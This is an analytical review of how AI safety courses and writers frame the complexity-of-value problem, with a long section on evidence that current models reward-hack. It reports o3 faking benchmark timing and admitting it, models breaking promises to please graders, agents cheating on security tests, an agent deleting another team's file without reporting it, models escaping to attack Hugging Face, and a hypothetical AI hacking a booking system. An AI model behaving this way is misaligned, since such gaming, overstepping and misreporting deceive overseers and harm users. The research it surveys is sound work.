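Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose a rater has true beliefs about 90 of 100 questions and false beliefs about the other ten, and rewards whatever matches those beliefs. If the chatbot answers all 100 truthfully, the honesty rule predicts 100 rewards and is wrong ten times, while the user-belief rule is never wrong. Now treat learning as a contest between two hypotheses, each of which claims to be right 90% of the time. Each of the ten cases multiplies the odds in favour of the user-belief rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and together they multiply the odds by

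9^10 ≈ 3.5 billion ≈ 2^31.7.

Honesty would have to be almost 32 bits simpler to break even. If the rater were wrong about only one question in 100, honesty would have to be about three bits simpler. Training a neural network isn't literally this calculation, so the figures only illustrate how simplicity and accuracy trade off.

Skade calls the general problem "niceness is not optimal". When mistakes in the feedback are predictable, a critic that predicts them has an advantage. Better tools for catching lies would help, but a cleverer AI might model its rater's psychology in enough detail to predict exactly what earns a reward. At the extreme, the critic comes to value reward itself. An AI that could take over the world might then seize its reward signal or create human-like creatures to supply more reward.

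The post offers two partial remedies. Developers could try to keep the AI from knowing about rewards and how people train AIs. They could also instil good values early and stop training the critic before it starts to value reward directly. Stopping early helps in the example above because fewer of the rater's mistakes have accumulated. But it gives the critic less time to learn anything complicated, and many good values may be complicated.

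### From writing values down to instilling them

In the story of the Outcome Pump, someone has to write a description of human values, and its length makes that difficult. Nobody writes such a description for Skade's chatbot, because training selects among possible goals. Complexity still matters there because a goal that takes more machinery to compute is at a disadvantage. That disadvantage depends on the length of the goal's description relative to those of rival goals, given what the world model already represents.

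Skade takes "do what the human wants" to mean doing what the human would like if they knew all the consequences. The world model could predict that quite well, but the idea is more complicated than "produce text that the human will like" and predicts reward less accurately. Honesty, by contrast, is worse only at predicting reward. The honesty example doesn't depend on human values being complex, since it would come out the same way if honesty were the only thing people cared about, provided that raters still made predictable mistakes.

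The use of an example from biology has changed in the same way. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay used insects that turned to cannibalism to show that people overlook repugnant ways of achieving a goal. Skade takes the case from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky and applies it to training. Biologists had thought of a pleasant solution and expected evolution to find it too. Developers may be making the same mistake when they assume that a system rewarded for completing tasks will learn to complete them as they intended.

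People may also be misled by their own experience of being honest. Skade favours the theory that the part of the human brain that generates reward responds to thoughts as well as events. Under this theory, imagining that friends would disapprove of a lie is unpleasant, even for someone almost certain that they will never find out. This would explain why most people hesitate to tell lies that nobody would catch, and why psychopaths, whose response would be very weak, mostly don't hesitate. The chatbot's critic has no such response, and nobody knows how to build one. The theory is speculative, but the contrast doesn't depend on its details, because the raters in the example can reward only what they notice.

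Skade's post also keeps the older claim that "human values are complex" and reproduces Frankena's list as an incomplete start. Most of the items come from emotions or brain circuits that people don't yet understand and that an AI would lack. Skade grants that an indirect target, in which the AI consults its model of a human to judge plans, is much less complex than the list. But this target needs qualifications, and each one makes it longer. It has to refer to what people endorse on reflection and not to their urges, or the AI might supply films that work like addictive drugs. It must also give the AI no reason to manipulate people into wanting easier things. More qualifications are needed because some past defenders of slavery might have changed their minds after more thought, and because a superintelligence would face questions that no human can yet understand.

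This leads to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea of idealised human wishes. Skade thinks a superintelligence would need something like CEV, because helpfulness is a property of actions and it is unclear how an AI would use it to rank entire histories of the universe. Skade admits to not having worked this case through, and thinks helpfulness could conceivably generalise well. The post gets the label "kept" because two of its four key problems are that niceness is less simple than it seems and that a superintelligence needs an especially complex target.

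In the comments, one reader argued that instead of aiming at such a target, developers will prefer an AI that follows instructions, because it is easier to build and sell. Skade replied that the first three problems were written with helpfulness and instruction-following in mind, and agreed that nobody should currently aim for CEV. The reader had also said that Yudkowsky disavowed CEV almost as soon as he published it, but withdrew this after others objected that he had rejected it only as a goal for a first superintelligence.

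A more technical exchange concerned natural abstractions, the hypothesis that many kinds of mind will form similar concepts. An alien studying Earth, for example, would probably form a concept of trees. Skade expects love and laughter to be less natural for a machine, and worries that a critic could learn a jumble of patterns with no human name. One commenter pointed out that the hypothesis mainly concerns the world model, which has to match a richly structured environment. The critic has to match only the reward, and each reward is a single number. Another replied that many such numbers carry a lot of information if a capable judge assigns them. Developers are starting to use language models as judges, with whatever criteria they choose, including ethical ones. This is a good reply to the claim that reward carries too little information to convey values, but a critic could still learn to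 predict the judge's mistakes.

### The exception for language models

Skade acknowledges that current language models do not work like the imaginary chatbot. They have no separate actor, world model and critic, and their training doesn't build a source of goals from scratch. They begin by generalising from text in which people reason, which Skade thinks "probably significantly contributes to current LLMs being mostly nice". Skade is unsure how long this will last, because the human-like starting point may matter less as developers add more reinforcement learning. Skade expects AIs eventually to rely more on reinforcement learning because language models learn much less efficiently than human brains.

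This is a large concession for a post whose main example is a chatbot. In the earlier arithmetic, a human-like starting point gives honesty a head start. A head start of 100 bits would easily outweigh ten of the rater's mistakes, which set honesty back about 32 bits, but not a hundred mistakes. Whether the system ends up honest depends on how strong the starting point is and how much flawed feedback follows, and Skade estimates neither. The example is a good argument that feedback alone is a poor way to instil honesty in a system with no human-like habits, but it is much weaker as a prediction about systems that begin with those habits.

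### What do Yudkowsky and Soares tell people who like their chatbots?

Yudkowsky and Soares published an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The part that *Resources for Chapter 4* introduces explains why it isn't easy to make AIs nice. Its answers start with how training shapes behaviour rather than with a list of human values.

One answer, on why training might not produce the intended goal, uses the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely has a mixture of such preferences. Any of them would lead it to paint the barn, so the painted barn doesn't show which ones it has or what it would do if it were much cleverer.

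Yudkowsky and Soares offer humans as a parallel, since evolution "trained" us to reproduce but few people volunteer to donate sperm or eggs. In an informal poll, they asked respondents whether they would pay $1 to have one of their own chromosomes in each of a million children born around the world. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 51% said yes, and at $10,000 the share fell to 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares divide a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell and equate the offer with having 21,739 children. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,500, which makes the refusals even more striking. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, because the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

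The poll illustrates that people can understand what evolution selected for and still not want it. But Carlsmith objects to the comparison with evolution on the grounds that language models learn the relevant concepts early, and that objection also applies here.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* addresses readers who are impressed by chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "answering questions about friendliness is not much evidence of friendliness". Their main example is chatbots that encourage delusions in vulnerable users, even though the same models recognise this behaviour as harmful and unethical when asked about it in general terms. They allow that a model six hours into a conversation may have trouble using what it knows. The problem would then be in applying the knowledge rather than in caring about it, so the example shows a gap between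 what models say and what they do, but not its cause.

Another of their examples fits the older argument better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as evidence of an inhuman psychology. It also looks a lot like the Outcome Pump, since the model kept the players safe but deprived them of nearly everything else they wanted from the game.

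They reasonably point out that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with strange drives that usually coincide with helping would both behave well in typical cases, so one has to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. But by the same reasoning, good conduct under pressure is evidence against strange drives.

The supplement still contains the claim that value is fragile. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a few humanlike drives in an AI would not produce a good future for humans. A superintelligence might pursue its own version of curiosity without being conscious, and might keep a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes, as conservationists might still remove malarial mosquitoes from nature. Flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so they will exist only if the AI cares about "exactly that". This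 answer counts as "kept" because partial concern for humans might be enough if value were not fragile.

The parable *Orthogonality* explains why an AI wouldn't correct such gaps itself. Two birds from a species that cares about having the correct number of stones in a nest discuss aliens who don't care about this. The boy bird thinks advanced aliens would surely fix their nests and acquire a sense of humour, since doing so would take almost no effort. The girl bird can imagine aliens wanting to change, but asks why they would choose those changes. The parable is a good reply to the idea that intelligence by itself leads to human values. It doesn't address an AI whose developers have deliberately, if imperfectly, trained it on those values.

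In his reply to the book, Carlsmith grants that less human-like motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers this difficulty important but distinct from the book's central argument. An AI that reliably declined to take control would not need exactly the right values.

### AISafety.info's older and newer answers

AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, has published several versions of the argument. *Why might we expect a superintelligence to be hostile by default?* argues that computers carry out precise commands without considering the many factors that people take into account by instinct. The instructions given to a superintelligence are likely to be imperfect, so good intentions are not enough to make it safe. This version is close to the argument's original form.

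A companion answer, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, accepts that the AI would know what people meant. In its example, an AI told to eradicate cancer as effectively as possible eradicates all living things, because any of them might develop cancer later. The AI knows that nobody intended this, but the command didn't mention acting in a way that humans would like. The answer compares the AI to people who use contraception although they know why evolution gave them a sex drive.

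The two examples support different conclusions, though a reader could easily take both as illustrations of one problem. The cancer AI pursues exactly the goal it was given, so a better specification would have prevented the disaster. Evolution selected consistently for reproduction and still produced creatures that wanted something else, so a better specification might not have helped. According to a footnote in the same answer, researchers disagree about how relevant evolution is to training AIs.

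AISafety.info's newer introductory series starts from today's chatbots. Its article *AI's goals may not match ours* distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". For current systems, it usually means controlling their visible behaviour, such as preventing them from producing slurs or advice on hiding a corpse. Companies mostly manage this, although users sometimes get round the restrictions. For systems much smarter than people, it would require them to value the right things "at a deep level", using concepts that keep their meaning far outside the circumstances of training. This version, labelled "reframed", places the remaining difficulty in the values and concepts behind an AI's behaviour, and that difficulty doesn't depend on whether human values have a short description.

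One reader of the LessWrong copy questioned whether AIs ought to share human goals. The reader imagined a superintelligence that adopts the teachings of Jesus, redistributes all wealth, dismantles weapons and removes national borders. The reader argued that this AI would be radically misaligned with humanity, judging by what people actually do. The comment is useful because "human values" could mean either what people's choices reveal or what they would endorse on reflection. But an AI that imposed a few admirable principles on everyone could still neglect things that people would endorse, such as having a say in the decision.

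### Cats, wishes and boats

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, an illustrated guide for general readers, divides many AI safety problems into problems with AI "logic" and problems with AI "intuition". Logic means working step by step, and intuition means recognising something all at once, as people recognise a cat. Nobody can state the rules they use to recognise one, which is why computers beat the world's best chess player more than two decades before they could match an average person at identifying cats.

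The comparison gives an accessible version of the complexity argument when applied to values. If people cannot write down how they recognise a cat, they are unlikely to be able to write down how they recognise a good life. This shows only that both are hard to capture in formal rules, not that values are *more* complex than cats. Case also lists problems that don't depend on anyone writing rules. Most goals lead to the same unsafe sub-goals, such as stopping others from interfering. An AI's intuition could also fail in part, leaving its skills intact but its goals broken, which is a plainer description of goal misgeneralisation.

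Rational Animations, the YouTube channel whose work BlueDot assigns, stays closest to Yudkowsky's original presentation. It animated the story of the Outcome Pump and followed it with a video on specification gaming. This order helps beginners because the second video connects the imaginary device to machine learning. But viewers may mistakenly take every badly rewarded agent as further evidence that human values are complex, even the boat, whose goal can be stated in one sentence.

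### Which versions survive Barnett's criticism?

Barnett argued that language models supply much of the usable specification that early writers expected to be hard to obtain. His argument most weakens introductions in which an AI receives a bare command. The cancer example on AISafety.info depends on the assumption that the command can't refer to what humans would like, but developers can now ask a language model whether people would accept a plan. The site's remark about computers and precise commands also describes chatbots poorly, since they usually respond to what users mean. Both examples would need a further reason why a powerful system would ignore or exploit the language model's judgment.

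Case's comparison with cats has a similar weakness as an argument for danger. Neural networks learned to recognise cats without anyone writing the rules, so the comparison explains why developers train systems on examples but not why the training should fail. The animated Outcome Pump still works as a story about how much a wish leaves out, a use Yudkowsky permits in his 2024 note.

The blogger dynomight goes further than Barnett and describes human values as a messy ball of heuristics. Evolution never required people to resolve trolley problems, dynomight argues, so they never formed coherent intuitions about them. On this view, values have no deep core that would make them harder to learn than mathematics or translation, and a capable AI could hardly avoid learning them as it learned about the world. Arbital took the same lack of a simple core as a reason to distrust good moral answers.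 dynomight is more convincing about learning, given how well models now discuss ethics, but this doesn't show that an AI will act on what it has learned.

The post *Constitutional AI Alignment* calls Anthropic's method of training Claude on a written constitution "a modern solution" to the problem in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations and rank responses. Like a legal standard, the constitution can be fairly short, so this is a practical answer to the problem of writing values down. But Claude is a fallible judge, so the difficulty Skade describes with human raters can recur when Claude does the ranking.

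Barnett's argument doesn't refute the barn example, the contraception comparison or AISafety.info's newer article. None of them depends on how long a description of good values would be, and Barnett never claimed that an AI would care about good values just because it had access to them. The supplement's claim about fragility, however, depends on what is missing from an AI's values. Barnett's argument doesn't refute that claim if training leaves an AI with a few humanlike drives, but it does if training can get the AI to adopt all of a good value function.

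Skade grants Barnett's main premise in the honesty example, because the world model already represents both what is true and what the user believes. Barnett's value function would still help if it replaced the human rater and made fewer mistakes. If it made only one predictable error per 10,000 answers, a million answers would contain 100 such errors, and on the earlier assumptions honesty would need a head start of about 317 bits. If the errors were random instead, a critic could gain nothing by learning the rater's beliefs, and honesty would no longer be at a disadvantage.

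## Does evidence from current models support teaching it as a motivation problem?

Teachers who present the difficulty as one of motivation are making a testable claim. It requires a model that can correctly say what its user or developer intended but acts against that intention. An experiment therefore has to establish both what a model knew and what it did on the same task. Programming tests suit this purpose because the goal is usually clear and cheating leaves traces in the code. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found models that sometimes understood the intention and acted against it. These experiments give much less support to the idea that specification is no longer a problem, because flawed rewards may have taught the models to cheat.

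### Models that cheat and admit it

The program that steered the boat in circles had no concept of a race, so it could not have identified its behavior as cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a mechanism that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. By contrast with the boat program, o3 could be asked about its plan, and when METR asked whether it adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

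A suspicious question might invite that answer, but on some other tasks o3 reliably said its cheating was in line with what users wanted. This makes the ten answers more credible, though it also suggests that some of the cheating came from misjudging the user. Because METR asked afterwards, the answers show only that o3 could recognise the conflict when someone pointed to it.

METR also tried stating the intention in advance. In a task about speeding up a training script, it added different instructions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and recorded how often the first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

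| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs and a rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about nine percentage points, so the differences between the rows mean little. But o3 planned to cheat in most runs under every instruction, and this evidence doesn't depend on its later account of what it knew. METR concedes that the Alzheimer's story was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. A smaller replication, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 cheated more than the other models tested, often after being told not to.

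o3 cheated unusually often on these tasks. Across METR's general collection of software tasks, it cheated in only 0.7% of runs. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring function for those tasks.

### Serving the developer or the grader

A model that cheats may still be trying to please its user but misjudge what the user would accept. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to test this by changing a model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they ask whether a model follows its developer or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The two usually agree, so a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it follows.

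Researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and manuals and trained two copies of a model on different sets of them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

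Each copy had to learn about both authorities because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an earlier trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too. Making the two authorities' wishes conflict blocks this inference.

The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for o3 that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. Converting them to odds allows a fair comparison, because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move:

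late: (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

early: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 2.1

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but by only about two early on. The 9% result matters as much as the 87% because the documents in that condition claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model usually kept its promise there against its developers' supposed wishes, so its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

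This is better evidence for the motivation problem than o3's confession, because the researchers supplied the knowledge and then watched what the model did with it. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. The result still comes from unfinished versions of one model, which the public never used. The documents may also have influenced the model in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made it break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

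### How often do models knowingly cheat?

Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits the phrase "knows but doesn't care" less well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concerns security tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules forbade some methods and targets, and an automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for violations. AISI tested five models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

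When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it permitted, and AISI acknowledges that they may have misunderstood the rules. They may also have been making excuses. The tests don't show which explanation is right, and the limits are easier to misread in a task that asks a model to hack than they were in METR's tasks. But in some runs, a model's written reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead. Those runs meet both conditions. Many of the other runs would count as mistakes under DeepMind's short definition of misalignment, which requires a system to cause harm "knowingly".

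Another way to supply the knowledge is to show a model that somebody has already rejected a cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, some of which did this, with six models and 20,111 agents (copies of a model working on tasks). When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and still 34% among those that saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

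The first figure isn't good evidence of a bad motive, because the instructions nearly permitted the shortcut. The 34% is better evidence, since those agents had a clear sign that the cheat was unwelcome. But the rejection seems to have deterred most of the agents that would have copied an accepted cheat. The deterred agents may have cared about the intention behind the task, or only about whether their own work would pass.

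Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) but far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

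In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The published rates count such conduct but don't measure whether the agent knew it was unwelcome, and the motivation claim requires evidence of both.

Evidence from current models shows that frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of capability. The surveys that Rogero compares disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. AISI likewise found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods have a large effect. But low rates of cheating don't establish good motives, because a model that cares only about its grader will behave well whenever it expects the grader to catch cheating.

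### Did training reward the cheating?

Developers may have taught the models to cheat without meaning to. In a footnote, METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. Its behaviour there is evidence that it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward. If so, the fault lay in the specification after all, because the developers wanted working programs but rewarded programs that passed the training tests.

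Rogero describes two cases from 2026 that fit this reading. In the first, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several models became fixated on goblins. In the second, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and their successes reinforced the habit. In July, some of them escaped onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

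Rogero attributes reward hacking to measures that "incompletely track the complexity of human aims", which restates the older argument. But most of the cases, like the boat race, can be explained without that argument. The rewards were faulty because it is hard to check whether a program really works.

The flawed-reward diagnosis explains how a model acquired a disposition, while the motivation diagnosis describes what the model is now disposed to do, including on tasks where nobody rewards cheating. Correcting the reward later may not undo what the model has learned. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that anticipates its grader perfectly will get full marks from a perfect grader, so further training has nothing to penalise.

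An experiment by Anthropic in November 2025 suggests that the reward is only part of the explanation. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this conduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The most successful remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating was allowed. They still got reward for cheating but showed much less of the other misconduct. What a model learned from the same faulty reward therefore depended on whether earning it meant disobeying anyone. The remedy has known gaps, and researchers don't yet understand well why it works.

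These studies show that a bad disposition can outlast or spread beyond the reward that produced it, which is reason enough to teach motivation as a separate subject. But none of them involved training a large model with a flawless grader, so they don't show that the disposition would have arisen without a flawed reward. The evidence for that still comes mainly from small systems, such as the agent that ran past the coin.

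### Can a learned judge serve as the specification?

If flawed rewards cause much of the trouble, a better judge might prevent it. Barnett's proposal to consult language models about what people value would supply one, provided the judge stays accurate when another system is optimized to score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly a learned judge loses accuracy under such optimization. Its models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are dated, but later researchers have built on the method.

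Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers to score highly on a small model and scored those answers with the large one. The experiment treats the large model's score as the true value and the small model's score as a proxy for it.

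In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small judge picks its favourite. Increasing n optimises harder. The researchers measured how far this moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

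With d as the square root of this quantity, the true score R, measured from the unoptimised model's average, followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β reflects how fast the judge's errors overtake it. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = 5, where the true score peaks at 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 the true score is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the answers are no better than they were before optimisation, although the small judge rates them higher than ever.

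Those round numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 would take about e^26, or 200 billion, answers to each question. The researchers stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2 and the true score on the invented curve would still be rising. In their experiments, the true score rose and then fell. Larger judges had a smaller β, so the true score began to fall only after more optimisation. The formula for reinforcement learning is R = d(α − β ln d), so values of α and β don't carry over from one method to the other.

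Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each additional point of proxy score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the true score keeps rising. A decline means that the judge's errors get systematically worse as answers become less familiar. For example, the judge may have learned from ordinary cases that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Carlsmith complained that the formal argument for fragility includes no account of when a proxy diverges from the truth. Gao and colleagues located the point of divergence for one kind of proxy, and found that it varies with the quality of the judge.

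Their curve doesn't depend on what the large model rated highly, so it is no evidence that human values are complex. They also acknowledge that the set-up leaves out a second gap, between the ratings people give and what those people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the earlier result to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. It found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. This weighs against CeSIA's earlier suggestion that direct preference optimisation might avoid the need for a safe numerical objective.

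Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the limit on the KL divergence. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of ln M is about 2.5 at the lower end and 3.6 at the upper, so on the bare formula 500 times as much data buys about 40% more improvement. They recommend letting optimisation grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data, because going faster risks overoptimising. They haven't yet tested the law with human raters. If it holds for them, people could make a learned judge safer to optimise by collecting more ratings, but only very slowly.

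*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives conditions under which virtually any objective based on outcomes rather than actions leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. It also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields valuable results. The theorem applies only where its conditions hold, but it is consistent with the experiments in one respect. Both indicate that whether a learned judge is an adequate specification depends on how hard something optimises against it.

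### Errors about the people who give the feedback

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the gap that Gao and colleagues left out, between people's ratings and their wishes, in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She recalled worrying nine or ten years earlier that a robot would lack common sense. Told to clean a room, it might sweep away a carefully built house of cards. Google's Gemini can now infer that the owner probably cares about the cards. Dragan now worries that developers can't reliably extract this knowledge and make it the target of training. They learn a reward from people's feedback instead.

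As with Christiano's chess player, any error in the developer's model of people becomes an error in the reward. Dragan gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. If the developer assumes that users know how the AI got its results, the thumbs-up will count as approval of the hacking during training.

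Other errors arise even when people see everything. Somebody with an addiction may reward an answer that feeds it and resent one that would help them quit. A little persuasion may be useful in every training example, so the learned reward may favour persuasion without limit. Dragan thinks an AI that stays uncertain about what people want would handle the persuasion case better, because it wouldn't assume that a lot of persuasion is good just because a little is. But uncertainty doesn't correct feedback that is consistently wrong in one direction. The honesty example in Skade's post depends on the same kind of predictable error.

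Dragan calls asking the model what people want, instead of using feedback, promising, but showed how unstable the answers could be. Someone asked a model whether it should make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. The model said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no. The example is from 2024 and newer models may be more consistent, but a system searching for approval would look for the wording that produces a yes.

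Dragan's account combines the two diagnoses: the model knows what people want, but developers gave it the wrong target. The genie in Bensinger's essay goes wrong in the same way. She adds that this knowledge makes a wrong target more dangerous. An AI that knew people would object to endless software updates would have a reason to deceive them, whereas one that sincerely thought they wanted the updates would have no reason to hide what it was doing, so they could correct it. This inference assumes that the AI plans ahead to pursue its target, and she regards the ability to do so in unfamiliar situations as the crux.

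### Which simplifications does the evidence permit?

A short course can fairly tell students that today's models usually understand ordinary requests and sometimes act against them anyway. o3's conduct illustrates this well, provided the teacher mentions that the researchers chose tempting tasks and that newer models range from almost never cheating to cheating most of the time. "AI systems know what we want but don't care" is too strong as a general description, because AISI's models called their cheating wrong in fewer than half of cases, and the agents in Vaid's experiments did respond to rejection, though not reliably.

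Teachers can also stop using the example of the robot that destroys the house of cards because it has no common sense. But they shouldn't say that specification is solved and only motivation remains. Developers still train models on rewards that miss part of what they want, and those rewards probably led to the cheating. A teacher with room for one example could use the promise experiment, then ask students what o3's graders must have rewarded for the model to become so attentive to them.

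However, reward hacking is a poor illustration of complex values. The overoptimisation result is more useful to a teacher who wants to keep part of the older argument, because it explains why maximising a judge's score may be unsafe even when the judge is right about nearly everything. This explanation doesn't rely on the claim that human values have no short description, which none of these experiments tested.

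## What do these choices show about what the field treats as settled?

No course, book or guide in the table below presents the complexity-of-value argument as superseded. The table includes one programme not covered in earlier sections, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group run by students at MIT. The last column shows the level of confidence in each label, which is low where the authors have published little more than titles.

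| Course, book or guide | Date | Label | Words or readings behind the label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's curriculum | 2022 | Absorbed | Rewards for complex tasks are hard to create; Christiano's goal inference essay is core | Medium |
| BlueDot Impact alignment course, misspecification unit | 2023 | Absorbed | "What failure looks like", on measurable targets in general | Medium |
| Same course, goal misgeneralisation unit | 2023 | Reframed | "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" | High |
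| Same course, agent foundations unit | 2023 | Omitted | Titles on idealised agents, logic and incentives | Medium |
| BlueDot Impact Alignment 201 | Undated | Kept | "AGI ruin" is core | High |
| BlueDot Impact alignment course | 2024 | Reframed | Cotra's saints, sycophants and schemers | High |
| BlueDot Impact Technical AI Safety | 2026 | Reframed, but absorbed in one video | Cotra's essay; a video on wishes and specification gaming | High |
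| BlueDot Impact AGI Strategy, earlier outline | 2026 | Omitted | Titles on threats and defences | Low |
| BlueDot Impact AGI Strategy, September outline | 2026 | None | Lesson titles only | – |
| Hendrycks's textbook | 2025 | Absorbed | Simple proxies leave out things that people value | Medium |
| AI Safety Atlas, specification chapter | 2023–24 | Absorbed | A full request "equates to conveying all human values" | High |
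| AI Safety Atlas, generalisation chapter | 2023 | Reframed | A perfect reward may still produce the wrong goal | High |
| Stanford CS186 | 2026 | Absorbed | A game of attacking short moral specifications | Medium |
| Harvard CS 2881R | 2025 | Omitted | "Inverse Reward Design" comes closest | Medium |
| Henderson's Princeton seminar | 2025 | Omitted | The paper on incomplete contracts is a choice, not a requirement | Medium |
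| MAIA | 2026 | Absorbed or omitted | A week on the gap between intended and operationalised goals | Low |
| Google DeepMind paper and short course | 2025 | Reframed | Misaligned goals can arise from correct training data | Medium |
| Ji and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Absorbed | Oversimplified rewards miss part of what people want | Low |
| Skade's series | 2026 | Kept | "Human values are complex"; Frankena's list | High |
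| Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement | 2025 | Kept | Partial concern for humans is not enough | High |
| AISafety.info, older answers | Undated | Kept | Computers carry out precise commands and ignore what people take for granted | Medium |
| AISafety.info, newer series | Undated | Reframed | An AI must value the right things "at a deep level" | Medium |
| Case's illustrated guide | Undated | Absorbed | Nobody can state the rules for recognising a cat | Low |
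| Rational Animations' videos | Undated | Kept | The Outcome Pump, followed by specification gaming | High |

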